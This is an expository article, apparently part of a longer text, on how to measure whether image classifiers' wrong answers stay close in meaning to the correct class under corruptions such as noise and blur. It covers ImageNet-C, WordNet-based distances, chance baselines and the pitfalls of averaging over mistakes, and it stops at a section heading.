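# Semantic Bias in the Errors of Image Classifiers under Distribution Shift

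## What is being measured when a classifier misreads a degraded image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. Researchers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer matches the label. Accuracy drops when the test images differ from the training images, a difference called distribution shift. Examples include blur, sensor noise, fog, and a change from photographs to drawings. Accuracy measures how many answers were wrong, but not which wrong answers the network gave.

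Suppose two networks receive the same noisy photograph of a husky. One answers "malamute", a sled dog that many people would mistake for a husky, and the other answers "bottle". Both score zero on that image, although the first answer suggests that some doglike features survived the noise and the second gives no sign of this. The "bottle" answer is taken from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018), which found that ResNet-152, a standard network of the time, gave that answer for almost every image under strong uniform noise.

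Semantic bias is the tendency of a classifier's wrong answers to be related in meaning to the correct class more often than a stated chance baseline predicts. Testing a network for it requires knowing how the network arrives at an answer, how to tabulate its errors, and which images were tested.

### How a classifier arrives at an answer

A network passes the pixels of an image through many layers of arithmetic. Just before the last layer, the image has become a feature vector $h$, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the common ResNet-50) that serves as the network's internal description of the picture. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for every class $k$, and computes a raw score, the logit:

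$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. In a toy network with three classes, the noisy husky might produce logits of 3.0 for malamute, 2.5 for husky and 0.5 for bottle. The exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6, so the probabilities are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, and the answer is "malamute". Accuracy also does not reflect that the correct class, husky, was a close second.

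An ordinary classifier assigns a probability to every class and returns the most probable one, even when the image is pure static. Researchers can therefore study the pattern of its answers to degraded images even when its accuracy has fallen close to chance.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table showing how often a classifier assigns images of each true class to each predicted class. The two below describe invented networks, each tested on 100 images of four classes. Rows are true classes and columns are predicted classes.

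Network A:

| True class | Husky | Malamute | Tabby cat | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 60 | 32 | 6 | 2 |
| Malamute | 31 | 60 | 7 | 2 |
| Tabby cat | 12 | 11 | 70 | 7 |
| Bottle | 3 | 3 | 4 | 90 |

Network B:

| True class | Husky | Malamute | Tabby cat | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 60 | 3 | 2 | 35 |
| Malamute | 4 | 60 | 1 | 35 |
| Tabby cat | 2 | 1 | 70 | 27 |
| Bottle | 4 | 3 | 3 | 90 |

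Correct answers lie on the diagonal. In both tables they add up to 280 out of 400, an accuracy of 70%, and the two networks also have the same number correct in each class. Each row shows how a network labelled the images of one class. Both networks misclassified 40 huskies, but network A labelled 32 of them as malamutes, while network B labelled 35 of them as bottles. Each column shows the true classes of the images given one label, and so how reliable that label is. Network B labelled 187 images as bottles, though the test contained only 100 bottles. A class that receives errors from many different true classes, as "bottle" does here, is called a sink class.

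Real matrices are harder to read. A matrix for 1,000 classes has 999,000 cells off the diagonal, but the standard test set has only 50,000 images, so nearly all of those cells are empty. Researchers therefore reduce the matrix to a few summary numbers or merge classes until the table is small enough to inspect.

### ImageNet and its corrupted copies

In this literature, "ImageNet" almost always means the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition starting in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version that became standard in 2012 has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. No class is an ancestor of another, so the list can't include both "dog" and "husky".

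Dog breeds make up 120 of the 1,000 classes on the ImageNet list, partly because the organisers replaced 90 classes with breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the reasons for the exact choice of the other classes are not entirely clear. This imbalance matters for the study of errors. For a photograph of a husky, 119 of the 999 possible wrong answers are other dogs, so a network that picked a wrong answer at random would still choose a dog about 12% of the time. A class with few related classes on the list has few possible near misses.

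Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the test set on which much of the later evidence rests. A corruption, in their sense, is an algorithmic degradation that leaves the correct label unchanged. ImageNet-C applies 15 of them to the validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
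- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five levels, which makes 75 degraded copies of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which some papers include in their evaluations. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports mean accuracy over all 19.

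Severity levels are comparable only within one type of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this, they divide a network's error rate on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network from 2012. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on this scale, compared with 100 for AlexNet, but the score still measures only how often a network is wrong. When a study finds different error patterns for fog and brightness at level 3, part of the difference may reflect how much of the object remained visible.

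CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from much smaller images, 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which come grouped into 20 superclasses of related classes.

### Sixteen categories for comparing people with networks

People naturally say "dog" rather than "malamute", and few could keep ImageNet's thousand classes in mind. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used the WordNet hierarchy to group a subset of them into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bottle, knife and airplane. Their human observers looked at an image for 200 milliseconds, then at a burst of noise that limits further processing in the brain, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The experiments covered twelve kinds of image manipulation and 82,880 trials.

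Geirhos and colleagues converted the output of a 1,000-class network into a broad category by summing the softmax probabilities of the fine classes in each category and choosing the category with the highest sum. This favours categories that contain many classes. If a network spread its probability evenly over all thousand classes, the method would choose "dog", because that category contains over a hundred breeds. Averaging within each category removes this advantage.

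Merging classes into 16 categories also hides errors between very similar classes. If a network labels a husky as a malamute, the answer counts as correct because both are dogs, and the mildest errors that still count are ones like labeling a dog as a cat. Results from 16 categories and from 1,000 classes therefore describe different parts of the error pattern, and a network could look very different in the two.

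### Natural shifts

Other test sets contain images that differ from the training photographs without any algorithmic degradation.

- ImageNet-v2: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure to get 10,000 new photographs, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.
- ImageNet-Sketch: Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, assembled sketch-like images that match the validation set in categories and scale.
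- ImageNet-R: Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 networks got wrong.
- ObjectNet: crowd workers supplied the images, with controls over background, rotation and viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

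ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A need care in any study of errors, because their makers picked the 200 classes so that mistakes would be egregious. They wanted to avoid confusions between similar classes, such as Norwich terrier and Norfolk terrier. Hendrycks and colleagues also noticed that some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, appeared far too often in the ImageNet-A shortlist, so they cut it until no confusion appeared more than 15 times. If errors on ImageNet-A are scattered and distant in meaning, that is partly a result of how the dataset was designed.

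There is also some evidence that artificial corruptions are reasonable substitutes for real ones, at least for blur. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-R, collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and report that performance on these correlates with performance on the synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C.

### Is ImageNet-C still a shift?

ImageNet-C tests a network on something new only if the training images lacked noise, blur and compression. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet alone, but it is doubtful for models such as CLIP, which were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) argues that ImageNet-C is no longer a distribution shift for such models, so a high score may show only that the training images included the same degradations.

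The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence. First, a search of LAION, a public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up pictures that look like the corrupted test images. Second, modern models' scores have flattened out on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still vary widely on the new LAION-C set. Third, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections through the statistics of their feature vectors, is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

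The search shows that the collection contains degraded images, but not how common they are. Flat scores are ambiguous because a model that had become robust would also produce them. The distance measure is the most direct of the three, but it compares two test sets and gives no threshold at which a shift begins or ends. Together, the evidence is strong enough to justify caution about inferring robustness from a web-scale model's ImageNet-C score. It does not affect results for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

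LAION-C applies six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, each at five levels. They rebuild the image as a mosaic of small photographs, shift strips of it sideways with displaced colours ("glitched"), redraw it in bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers cut from other photographs, or lay a checkerboard of light and dark over it. The 131,040 images fall into 16 superclasses, a different list from the 2018 one, with fish, fruit and snake among the additions. The best model that Li and colleagues list averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on the distortions raised one large model's accuracy on the vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so at least with that distortion, the image still holds enough information to identify the object.

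Two of these distortions, mosaics and stickers, complicate the study of errors. They contain pieces of other ImageNet photographs, so an answer can be wrong by the label but partly right about the picture. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labelled a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly, it explained that many of the small pictures showed butterflies. Li and colleagues found the same behaviour with stickers in both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

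### Three patterns that errors can show

A classifier's wrong label can be close to the correct one in meaning, as when it labels a husky a malamute, or the two classes can look alike. The error can also reflect a fixed preference for certain classes, in which case the image has little effect on the label. The rest of the text is an attempt to distinguish these patterns.

A classifier's error can have an understandable visual cause even when the wrong label is far in meaning from the right one. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues described networks that mistook digital clocks for keyboards or calculators, and others that seemed to rely on colour and texture. Some mistakes came from the surroundings, with hummingbird feeders leading to the label "hummingbird" and snow to "shovel". These are impressions from browsing the images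 rather than counts.

A fixed preference instead concentrates errors in one column of the confusion matrix, and the rows look alike apart from the diagonal, as they nearly do in network B. The preference can also depend on the corruption. The ResNet-152 that labelled images "bottle" under uniform noise tended to predict "dog" or "bird" when Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the phase of the image, which displaces its edges and contours.

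A single error is rarely enough to identify which pattern produced it. Huskies and malamutes are closely related and also look alike, so confusing them fits either of the first two explanations. A network that labels a phase-scrambled cat "dog" would probably give a scrambled truck the same label, even though the cat error looks like a near miss between two furry household animals.

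## How is the semantic closeness of a wrong answer measured?

A study of thousands of errors needs a number for how close each pair of classes is in meaning, so that "husky" counts as closer to "malamute" than to "bottle". Researchers take these numbers from a taxonomy, text, people's ratings or a trained network. They then average them over a test set, and careful researchers also compare the average with what chance would produce. The averaging often matters more than the choice of numbers, because it can improve a network's score when the network makes more errors.

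### Distances in WordNet

Most studies of ImageNet classifiers measure semantic closeness with WordNet, because every ImageNet class is already in its hierarchy. A toy hierarchy of eight classes can show how the measures work. Husky and malamute are dogs, tabby and Persian are cats, bottle and jug are vessels, and truck and bus are vehicles. Dogs and cats fall under "animal", vessels and vehicles fall under "artefact", and both of these categories fall under the root.

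Path similarity depends only on $\ell(a,b)$, the number of steps on the shortest route through the hierarchy from class $a$ to class $b$:

$$\text{path}(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+\ell(a,b)}$$

The route from husky to malamute takes two steps, up to "dog" and down again, so their similarity is 1/3. A class compared with itself scores 1.

Wu-Palmer similarity also depends on how specific the shared category is. Let $c$ be the lowest common ancestor of the two classes, meaning the most specific category that contains both. Then

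$$\text{WP}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}$$

where depth counts levels from the top and the root has depth 1. Leacock-Chodorow similarity goes back to the path length but takes its logarithm, scaled by the depth $H$ of the deepest class:

$$\text{LC}(a,b) = -\ln\frac{\ell(a,b)+1}{2H}$$

*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) used all three measures to compare the arrangement of classes in WordNet with the similarities inside trained networks. The table below shows the values of these measures for the toy hierarchy. The last column shows LCA distance, defined later, where lower values mean that classes are closer.

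| Pair | Steps | Path | Wu-Palmer | Leacock-Chodorow | LCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, malamute | 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Husky, tabby | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Husky, truck | 6 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 3 |

The measures rank the pairs in the same order here because the tree is regular, but some branches of WordNet are much deeper than others. Two classes at level 4 with a common parent have a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.75, while two such classes at level 13 have 0.92. Path similarity is 1/3 in both cases.

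Wu-Palmer values also run high, which makes them easy to misread. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, computed the similarity of all pairs of ImageNet classes and found that half score above 0.4. Brain coral and jackfruit, which have very little in common, score 0.46. An average of 0.45 over a network's errors is therefore about what a typical random pair of classes would score, although it may sound like moderate closeness.

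Mopuri and colleagues dealt with this by counting a changed label as semantic damage only if its similarity to the original label is below 0.7, a threshold that 95% of the label pairs fall below. This makes the score easy to read, but it treats all errors on the same side of the threshold as equal.

### LCA distance

LCA distance starts from the true class and measures how far up the hierarchy one must go to find a category that also contains the predicted class. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, write it as

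$$D(\hat y, y) = f(y) - f(\text{LCA}(y,\hat y))$$

for true class $y$ and predicted class $\hat y$. The function $f$ says how specific a node is, and there are two common choices for it.

One option is to use depth in the WordNet hierarchy, counting the levels from the true class up to the closest ancestor it shares with the predicted class. If husky is at level 12, bottle at level 8 and their common ancestor at level 3, the distance is 9 for a husky labelled "bottle" and 5 for a bottle labelled "husky". The two distances differ only because WordNet has more levels above dogs than above bottles.

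The other choice is information content, which depends on how many classes lie under a node. In the toy hierarchy, a node with $n$ of the eight classes under it has information content $\log_2(8/n)$. A single class has 3 bits, "dog" has 2, "animal" has 1 and the root has 0. Mistaking a husky for a malamute therefore gives a distance of $3-2=1$, and mistaking it for a truck gives $3-0=3$. Shi and colleagues used information content in their main experiments.

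With this choice the formula simplifies. For $N$ classes,

$$D = \log_2 N - \log_2\frac{N}{n} = \log_2 n$$

so the distance is just the logarithm of the number of classes under the common ancestor. It no longer matters which of the two classes is the true one. Large groups become expensive, however. Two dog breeds with no shared category narrower than "dog" would be $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ apart on the ImageNet list, where the maximum is about 10. Most people would forgive that mistake more readily than the number suggests. The number does reflect how easily a random guess could land among 120 breeds.

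A related measure is the height of the common ancestor, counted in steps down to its furthest leaf. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) uses it on two datasets. The first, tieredImageNet-H, has 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13. WordNet lets a category have several parents, so the paper alters it slightly to get this tree. The second, iNaturalist'19, has 1,010 classes of organisms in a biological taxonomy. The paper also tries the Jiang-Conrath distance, another standard WordNet measure, and finds no meaningful difference in the results.

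Switching measures can still reverse a ranking, because different measures space the same pairs differently. Suppose one network makes 100 errors in the toy hierarchy, all of them dogs taken for cats, and another makes 45 errors between siblings and 55 across the root. The second network is worse on average by LCA distance (2.1 against 2.0) but better by path similarity (0.23 against 0.20). This is because path similarity is much higher for very near errors but varies little among distant ones.

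Absolute values cannot be compared across studies either. Bertinetto and colleagues report an average height of 6.97 for the mistakes of a standard ResNet-18 on tieredImageNet-H, and Shi and colleagues report an LCA distance of 6.64 for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. These numbers come from different trees and have different units.

### Superclasses, word vectors and human ratings

A much simpler approach is to count how many errors stay within the right superclass:

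$$S = \frac{\text{errors whose predicted class shares the true superclass}}{\text{all errors}}$$

This differs from superclass accuracy, which also counts correctly classified images and so rises with ordinary accuracy. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, computed both the share $S$ and the average path similarity of errors on CIFAR-100, and reported that the two followed almost identical trends. For a dataset with superclasses of equal size, $S$ seems to lose little information compared with path similarity.

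Measuring closeness by superclass depends on how the makers of the dataset grouped the classes. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two superclasses and puts buses in one and streetcars in the other, so a bus labelled "streetcar" counts as a far error, just like a bus labelled "orchid".

Text offers a way to compare classes without any taxonomy. A language model or a word-vector method turns each class name into a vector $e$, with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

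$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a\rVert\,\lVert e_b\rVert}$$

Bertinetto and colleagues describe several classifiers that use word vectors as training targets, including DeViSE, which takes its vectors from Wikipedia text. They could not run DeViSE on iNaturalist'19 because the dataset's class identifiers did not occur in that text. A word vector also mixes the meanings of an ambiguous name such as "crane", which ImageNet uses for both a bird and a machine. Shared context is only a rough sign that two things are of the same kind, because words like "husky" and "sled" often appear together in text even though one is an animal and the other a vehicle.

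WordNet avoids mixing the different meanings of a class name only if someone picks the right entry for that name. Filus and colleagues had to do this by hand for some CIFAR-100 labels, such as "plate", whose default WordNet meaning did not match the object in the pictures.

People can also rate the mistakes directly. In *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) showed 50 online workers a grid of 36 sample images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The workers rated from 0 to 4 how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine. Olmo and colleagues compared these ratings with WordNet path similarity and with an existing collection of 511,400 human labels for individual CIFAR-10 images.

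The sources differ in places. For example, cars and trucks are closer in the ratings and in WordNet than in the labels for individual images. This makes sense because the image labels record which classes people mixed up, while the ratings record which mix-ups people would forgive. The ratings arguably come closest to what people ordinarily mean by "a better mistake", but they don't measure meaning alone, since the workers were looking at pictures. The method also scales badly, since ten classes need 90 ratings from each person and a thousand would need 999,000.

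### Similarities taken from a network

Some measures use no outside knowledge and ask which classes a trained network treats as alike. The simplest compares the weight vectors of the last layer, which act as templates for the classes:

$$\text{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

Mopuri and colleagues use this as a measure of visual similarity, reasoning that the network learned its templates from images alone. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, 95% of class pairs score below 0.1. They argue that the measure generalizes across networks, because the variance of the similarities across four networks averaged only 0.0006. That is a standard deviation of about 0.024, which is not negligible when a score of 0.1 is already unusually high.

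Shi and colleagues built a class hierarchy from the features of each of 75 networks. For each network, they averaged the feature vectors of each class and grouped the averages with K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. They used nine levels, with the number of clusters increasing in powers of two. Classes that stay together at the fine levels count as close. K-means ran separately at each level, so a small cluster need not lie inside a single larger one, as it would in a real tree.

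A hierarchy built from a network's features is useful for datasets that have no taxonomy, but it cannot by itself establish semantic bias. If the network represents snow scenes similarly, the hierarchy may put "husky" next to "snowplow", and confusing the two would count as a near miss. The test is more informative when the hierarchy and the errors come from different networks, but two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same misleading associations.

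### General answers and free text

All of these measures assume that the network picks one class from a fixed list. Vision-language models such as CLIP can do this by choosing the class name that best matches the image, and Shi and colleagues included 39 such models in their comparison. A multimodal model that writes its answer in words may output "a dog" for a photograph of a husky, which is true but incomplete, and a plain accuracy score would count it as wrong.

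Older work on hierarchical classification has a measure that handles this case. Write $\hat P$ for the predicted category together with everything above it except the root, and $\hat T$ for the same set built from the true class. Hierarchical precision and recall are then

$$hP = \frac{|\hat P \cap \hat T|}{|\hat P|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|\hat P \cap \hat T|}{|\hat T|}$$

In the toy hierarchy, if a classifier labels a husky "dog", the answer's set is {animal, dog} and the true label's set is {animal, dog, husky}. Precision is 1 because everything in the answer's set is true, and recall is 2/3 because the breed is missing. The answer "malamute" scores 2/3 on both.

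Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, developed a newer family of scores. Their basic one is path length rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$PL = \frac{\ell_{\max} - \ell(T,P)}{\ell_{\max}}$$

The others put a weight on every edge of the hierarchy, chosen so that the weights from the root down to any leaf add up to 1. The reward $L$ is the total weight from the root down to the common ancestor of the true node $T$ and the predicted node $P$. The penalty $Q$ is the total weight on the path between $T$ and $P$. A combined score puts the two together:

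$$LPP = \frac{L - Q + 2}{3}$$

With equal weights of 1/3 in the toy hierarchy, answering "dog" for a husky earns a reward of 2/3 and a penalty of 1/3, giving a score of 0.78. "Malamute" scores 0.67, "animal" 0.56 and "tabby" 0.33, which seems about the right order.

One flaw is that a correct answer above the leaf level cannot score 1. If the true label and the answer are both "dog", the score is 0.89. Lanus and colleagues correct this by dividing the score by the highest score possible for the true node, or for the predicted node. The two resulting scores are no longer symmetric, and they can be combined into an F-measure, as precision and recall are.

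For an ordinary ImageNet classifier most of this machinery makes no difference. If $T$ and $P$ are both leaves, each is a weight of $1-L$ away from the common ancestor, so $Q = 2(1-L)$ and

$$LPP = \frac{L - 2(1-L) + 2}{3} = L$$

The best possible score for any leaf is 1, so the two corrections also have no effect. The new scores are useful only when labels or answers can be at different levels of the hierarchy.

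So far, the evidence for these measures comes from invented classifiers. Lanus and colleagues compared a cautious classifier, which tends to answer with a parent category, with an aggressive one, which tends to be too specific. Which one scored higher depended on the weights. When they divided by the best score for the true node, the cautious classifier scored 0.89 and the aggressive one 0.74 with most of the weight near the leaves, but 0.96 and 0.98 with most of it near the root. One combination worked badly: when they divided by the best score for the predicted node and put most of the weight near the leaves, a classifier that always gave the most distant answer scored 0.77, higher than the cautious one's 0.62.

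Free-text replies must be matched to nodes of the hierarchy before any of these formulas apply. String matching is transparent but fails on synonyms and descriptions such as "a sled dog with blue eyes". Comparing text embeddings or asking another language model to choose the node handles more replies but introduces new errors. If the matching step is biased toward common categories, the tested model will appear to be biased toward them too. The tested model can also hedge between two breeds, list several objects, or decline to answer. Dropping refusals is risky because a model that refuses on the hardest images would be judged only on the easier ones. A sensible minimum is to report how many replies were not matched to any node and to check a sample of the matches by hand.

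### What would chance produce?

A closeness score is evidence of semantic bias only if it beats the score of errors that ignore the image. The simplest baseline assumes that every wrong class is equally likely. In CIFAR-100, each class shares its superclass with four others, and there are 99 possible wrong answers. A random error therefore lands in the right superclass

$$\frac{4}{99} \approx 4\%$$

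of the time. In the toy hierarchy, each class has one sibling at distance 1, two classes at distance 2 and four at distance 3, so random errors have an average distance of

$$\frac{1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 + 4\cdot3}{7} \approx 2.43$$

A network with an average of 2.4 shows essentially no semantic bias, even though 2.4 is below the maximum of 3.

The uniform baseline, which treats every wrong label as equally likely, is misleading when a network predicts some labels much more often than others. For example, a program that labels every image in the ImageNet validation set "husky" makes 49,950 errors. Of these, 5,950 (about 12%) are semantically close, because the images show one of the 119 other dog breeds. Under the baseline, only 1.4% of errors would confuse one breed with another. The program therefore makes such errors at about eight times the baseline rate, although its labels contain no information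 about the images.

Real networks can behave a little like this. Mopuri and colleagues studied universal perturbations, each a single faint pattern that makes a network err when added to almost any image. With one such pattern added, GoogLeNet assigned all 50,000 validation images to 17% of the classes. They note that these patterns also caused confusion among dog breeds, despite the few labels that dominated the answers. If some of those labels are breeds, they may have caused the confusion.

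A better baseline keeps the observed frequencies and breaks only the link between image and answer. In practice one takes all the misclassified images, shuffles the wrong labels among them, and discards any pairing that happens to be correct. With $r_i$ errors on images of class $i$ and $c_j$ errors that received label $j$, the expected distance is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} r_i\, c_j\, D_{ij}}{\sum_{i\neq j} r_i\, c_j}$$

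For the program that always says "husky", shuffling changes nothing, so its observed score equals the baseline and its apparent bias vanishes.

The two invented networks from the previous section's confusion matrices show the same effect. Each made 120 errors. Swaps between husky and malamute made up 63 of these (53%) in network A and 7 (6%) in network B, whose sink class was "bottle". If all wrong answers were equally likely, the share would be 17% for both. Shuffling the labels gives 36% for network A and 5% for network B. Against the shuffled baseline, network A still shows semantic bias, though less than against the uniform one, and network B makes about as many dog-for-dog errors as expected from its label frequencies.

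Discarding the correct pairings after shuffling changes the frequencies slightly. This should rarely matter with a thousand classes, but with four, refitting the frequencies exactly raises network A's baseline to 46%. The shuffled baseline can also remove some of the bias it is meant to reveal. Network A predicted many dog labels because it confused its two dog classes with each other, but the shuffled baseline counts those labels as a general preference for dogs. The uniform baseline tends to overstate semantic bias when a network has a well-placed sink class, and the shuffled baseline tends to understate it, so reporting both is safer.

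### The trouble with averaging over mistakes

Mistake severity is the average semantic distance over wrong answers only. This average can improve even when the network gets worse.

Suppose a model makes 20 errors on 100 images: 15 near ones at distance 1 and 5 far ones at distance 3. Its mistake severity is $(15+15)/20 = 1.5$. A second model gives the same answers except that it corrects 10 of the near errors. Its mistake severity rises to $(5+15)/10 = 2.0$, even though it does no worse on any image, because fewer near errors remain to pull the average down.

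Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, state the general condition. If a model makes $m$ mistakes with total distance $d_h$, and another model makes the same mistakes plus $n$ more with total distance $d_l$, then

$$\frac{d_h + d_l}{m+n} \leq \frac{d_h}{m} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac{d_l}{n} \leq \frac{d_h}{m}$$

Extra mistakes improve a model's LCA distance as long as they are milder than its existing average. Shi and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model built to always answer with the class nearest to the right one, which would have an excellent LCA distance and zero accuracy.

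Karthik and colleagues found the problem in published methods that train networks to make milder mistakes, such as soft labels, which give related classes a share of the training target. They counted the mistakes at each distance and found that the networks whose average distance improved most made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network, but many more mild ones.

In results from Bertinetto and colleagues on tieredImageNet-H, the ranking of two methods depends on whether correct answers are included in the average. Among wrong answers alone, a method by Barz and Denzler that trains on vectors derived from the hierarchy had a mistake severity of 6.69, compared with 6.97 for ordinary training. Over all images, with correct answers counted as 0, Barz and Denzler's method averaged 2.78, compared with 2.20 for ordinary training, because its error rate of 41.5% was ten points higher.

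The average over all images has a weakness too, because it is simply

$$\bar D_{\text{all}} = \text{error rate} \times \text{mistake severity}$$

For ordinary training this gives $0.316 \times 6.97 = 2.20$. The product is hard to game, but it mostly tracks accuracy, because error rates differ between networks far more than mistake severities do. When Bertinetto and colleagues plotted it against the error rate, the points for all their methods fell almost on a straight line. The ImageNet organisers had dropped a similar hierarchical score years earlier because it ranked the competition entries in the same order as accuracy.

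Including classes below the top answer helps somewhat. Bertinetto and colleagues also averaged the distance of a network's $k$ most probable classes from the correct class over all images. With $k=5$, at least four of the five classes are wrong on every image, so every image contributes regardless of how many mistakes the network makes. By this measure, Barz and Denzler's method did better than ordinary training, with an average distance of 5.13 against 5.63. It seems to have ranked related classes higher while choosing the right one less often.

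The same network can also make closer or more distant errors depending on the rule for choosing its answer. Karthik and colleagues chose the class with the lowest expected distance under the network's probabilities instead of the most probable class. They proved that this rule never changes an answer whose probability exceeds one half. If a network assigns 0.4 to bottle, 0.3 to husky and 0.3 to malamute, the usual answer is "bottle", with an expected distance of $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ in the toy hierarchy. "Husky" has an expected distance of $0.4 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.5$, so the new rule gives "husky". Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same rule.

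The same selection problem affects comparisons across corruption levels, even with a single network. As noise increases, the network misclassifies images it used to get right, so the averages at different levels cover different sets of images. Suppose the network misclassifies 10 of 100 images at level 1, five of them at distance 1 and five at distance 3, for an average of 2.0. At level 3 it repeats all ten errors and adds ten new ones at distance 1. The average falls to 1.5, which makes the mistakes look milder, although no individual answer moved closer to the correct class. If the new errors were all at distance 3 instead, the average would rise to 2.5, which would be just as misleading because the original ten answers would not have changed.

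Using a fixed set of images removes this effect. One option is to track how the distance of a network's answers changes on the images it gets wrong at every level. These are the hardest images in the test set, so the result may not hold for the rest. Averaging over all images also keeps the sample fixed and includes the easier ones, but the result then largely follows accuracy. The most informative option is probably to report how many images per thousand received the right answer, a near wrong answer and a far wrong answer at each level. Readers can then see whether far errors replaced near errors or correct answers. The chance baseline also needs recomputing at each level, because the frequencies of the predicted classes can shift as the images degrade.

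### Direction, appearance and several valid labels

Path similarity, Wu-Palmer and Leacock-Chodorow give the same value whichever of two classes is the true one. Confusion between two classes is often mostly in one direction. Network B, for example, labelled 35% of huskies as bottles and 4% of bottles as huskies. Some methods discard the direction even when the data contain it. Filus and colleagues average the two rates for each pair to get a symmetric similarity from a confusion matrix, which would turn 35% and 4% into 19.5% and hide the sink class. LCA distance with depth does depend on direction, but only through the depth of the true class in the hierarchy, not through the network's behaviour. Measuring direction in the network's errors requires separate tools, such as response entropy and measures of asymmetry.

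Taxonomies also leave out appearance. Brain coral and jackfruit are both round and bumpy, and their templates in GoogLeNet have a similarity of 0.23, while 95% of pairs score below 0.1. WordNet puts them about as far apart as a random pair of classes. Mopuri and colleagues give another example in yurts and alps, which have similar outlines and often similar surroundings. A WordNet measure treats an error between such classes as semantically distant, even though the pictures make it easy to understand. Two classes can also share a close ancestor in WordNet and look nothing alike. Template similarity captures appearance to some extent, but it reflects whatever the network learned, including background.

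None of these measures distinguishes a wrong answer from a second correct one. ImageNet has separate classes for eggnog and mixing bowls, and photographs of eggnog usually show it in a bowl. A network that answers "mixing bowl" has named something in the picture, but the WordNet distance between a drink and a utensil is large, so the answer counts as a distant error. Lanus and colleagues leave images with several labels to future work. Where annotators have listed every valid label for an image, one can measure the distance to the nearest of them, which is zero if the network names any object present. Without such lists, some of the errors that look most distant in meaning will be correct labels for another object in the image.

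## Do classifiers confuse related classes on clean images?

When ImageNet classifiers mislabel clean images, most of their wrong answers are closely related to the correct one. Studies using quite different methods have reported this for networks built between 2012 and 2023. Any claim about the effect of noise or blur needs this baseline, because corruption can't be the cause of a pattern that already exists on clean images. It is harder to determine how much of the pattern comes from the class list itself.

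### Errors fall in nested blocks

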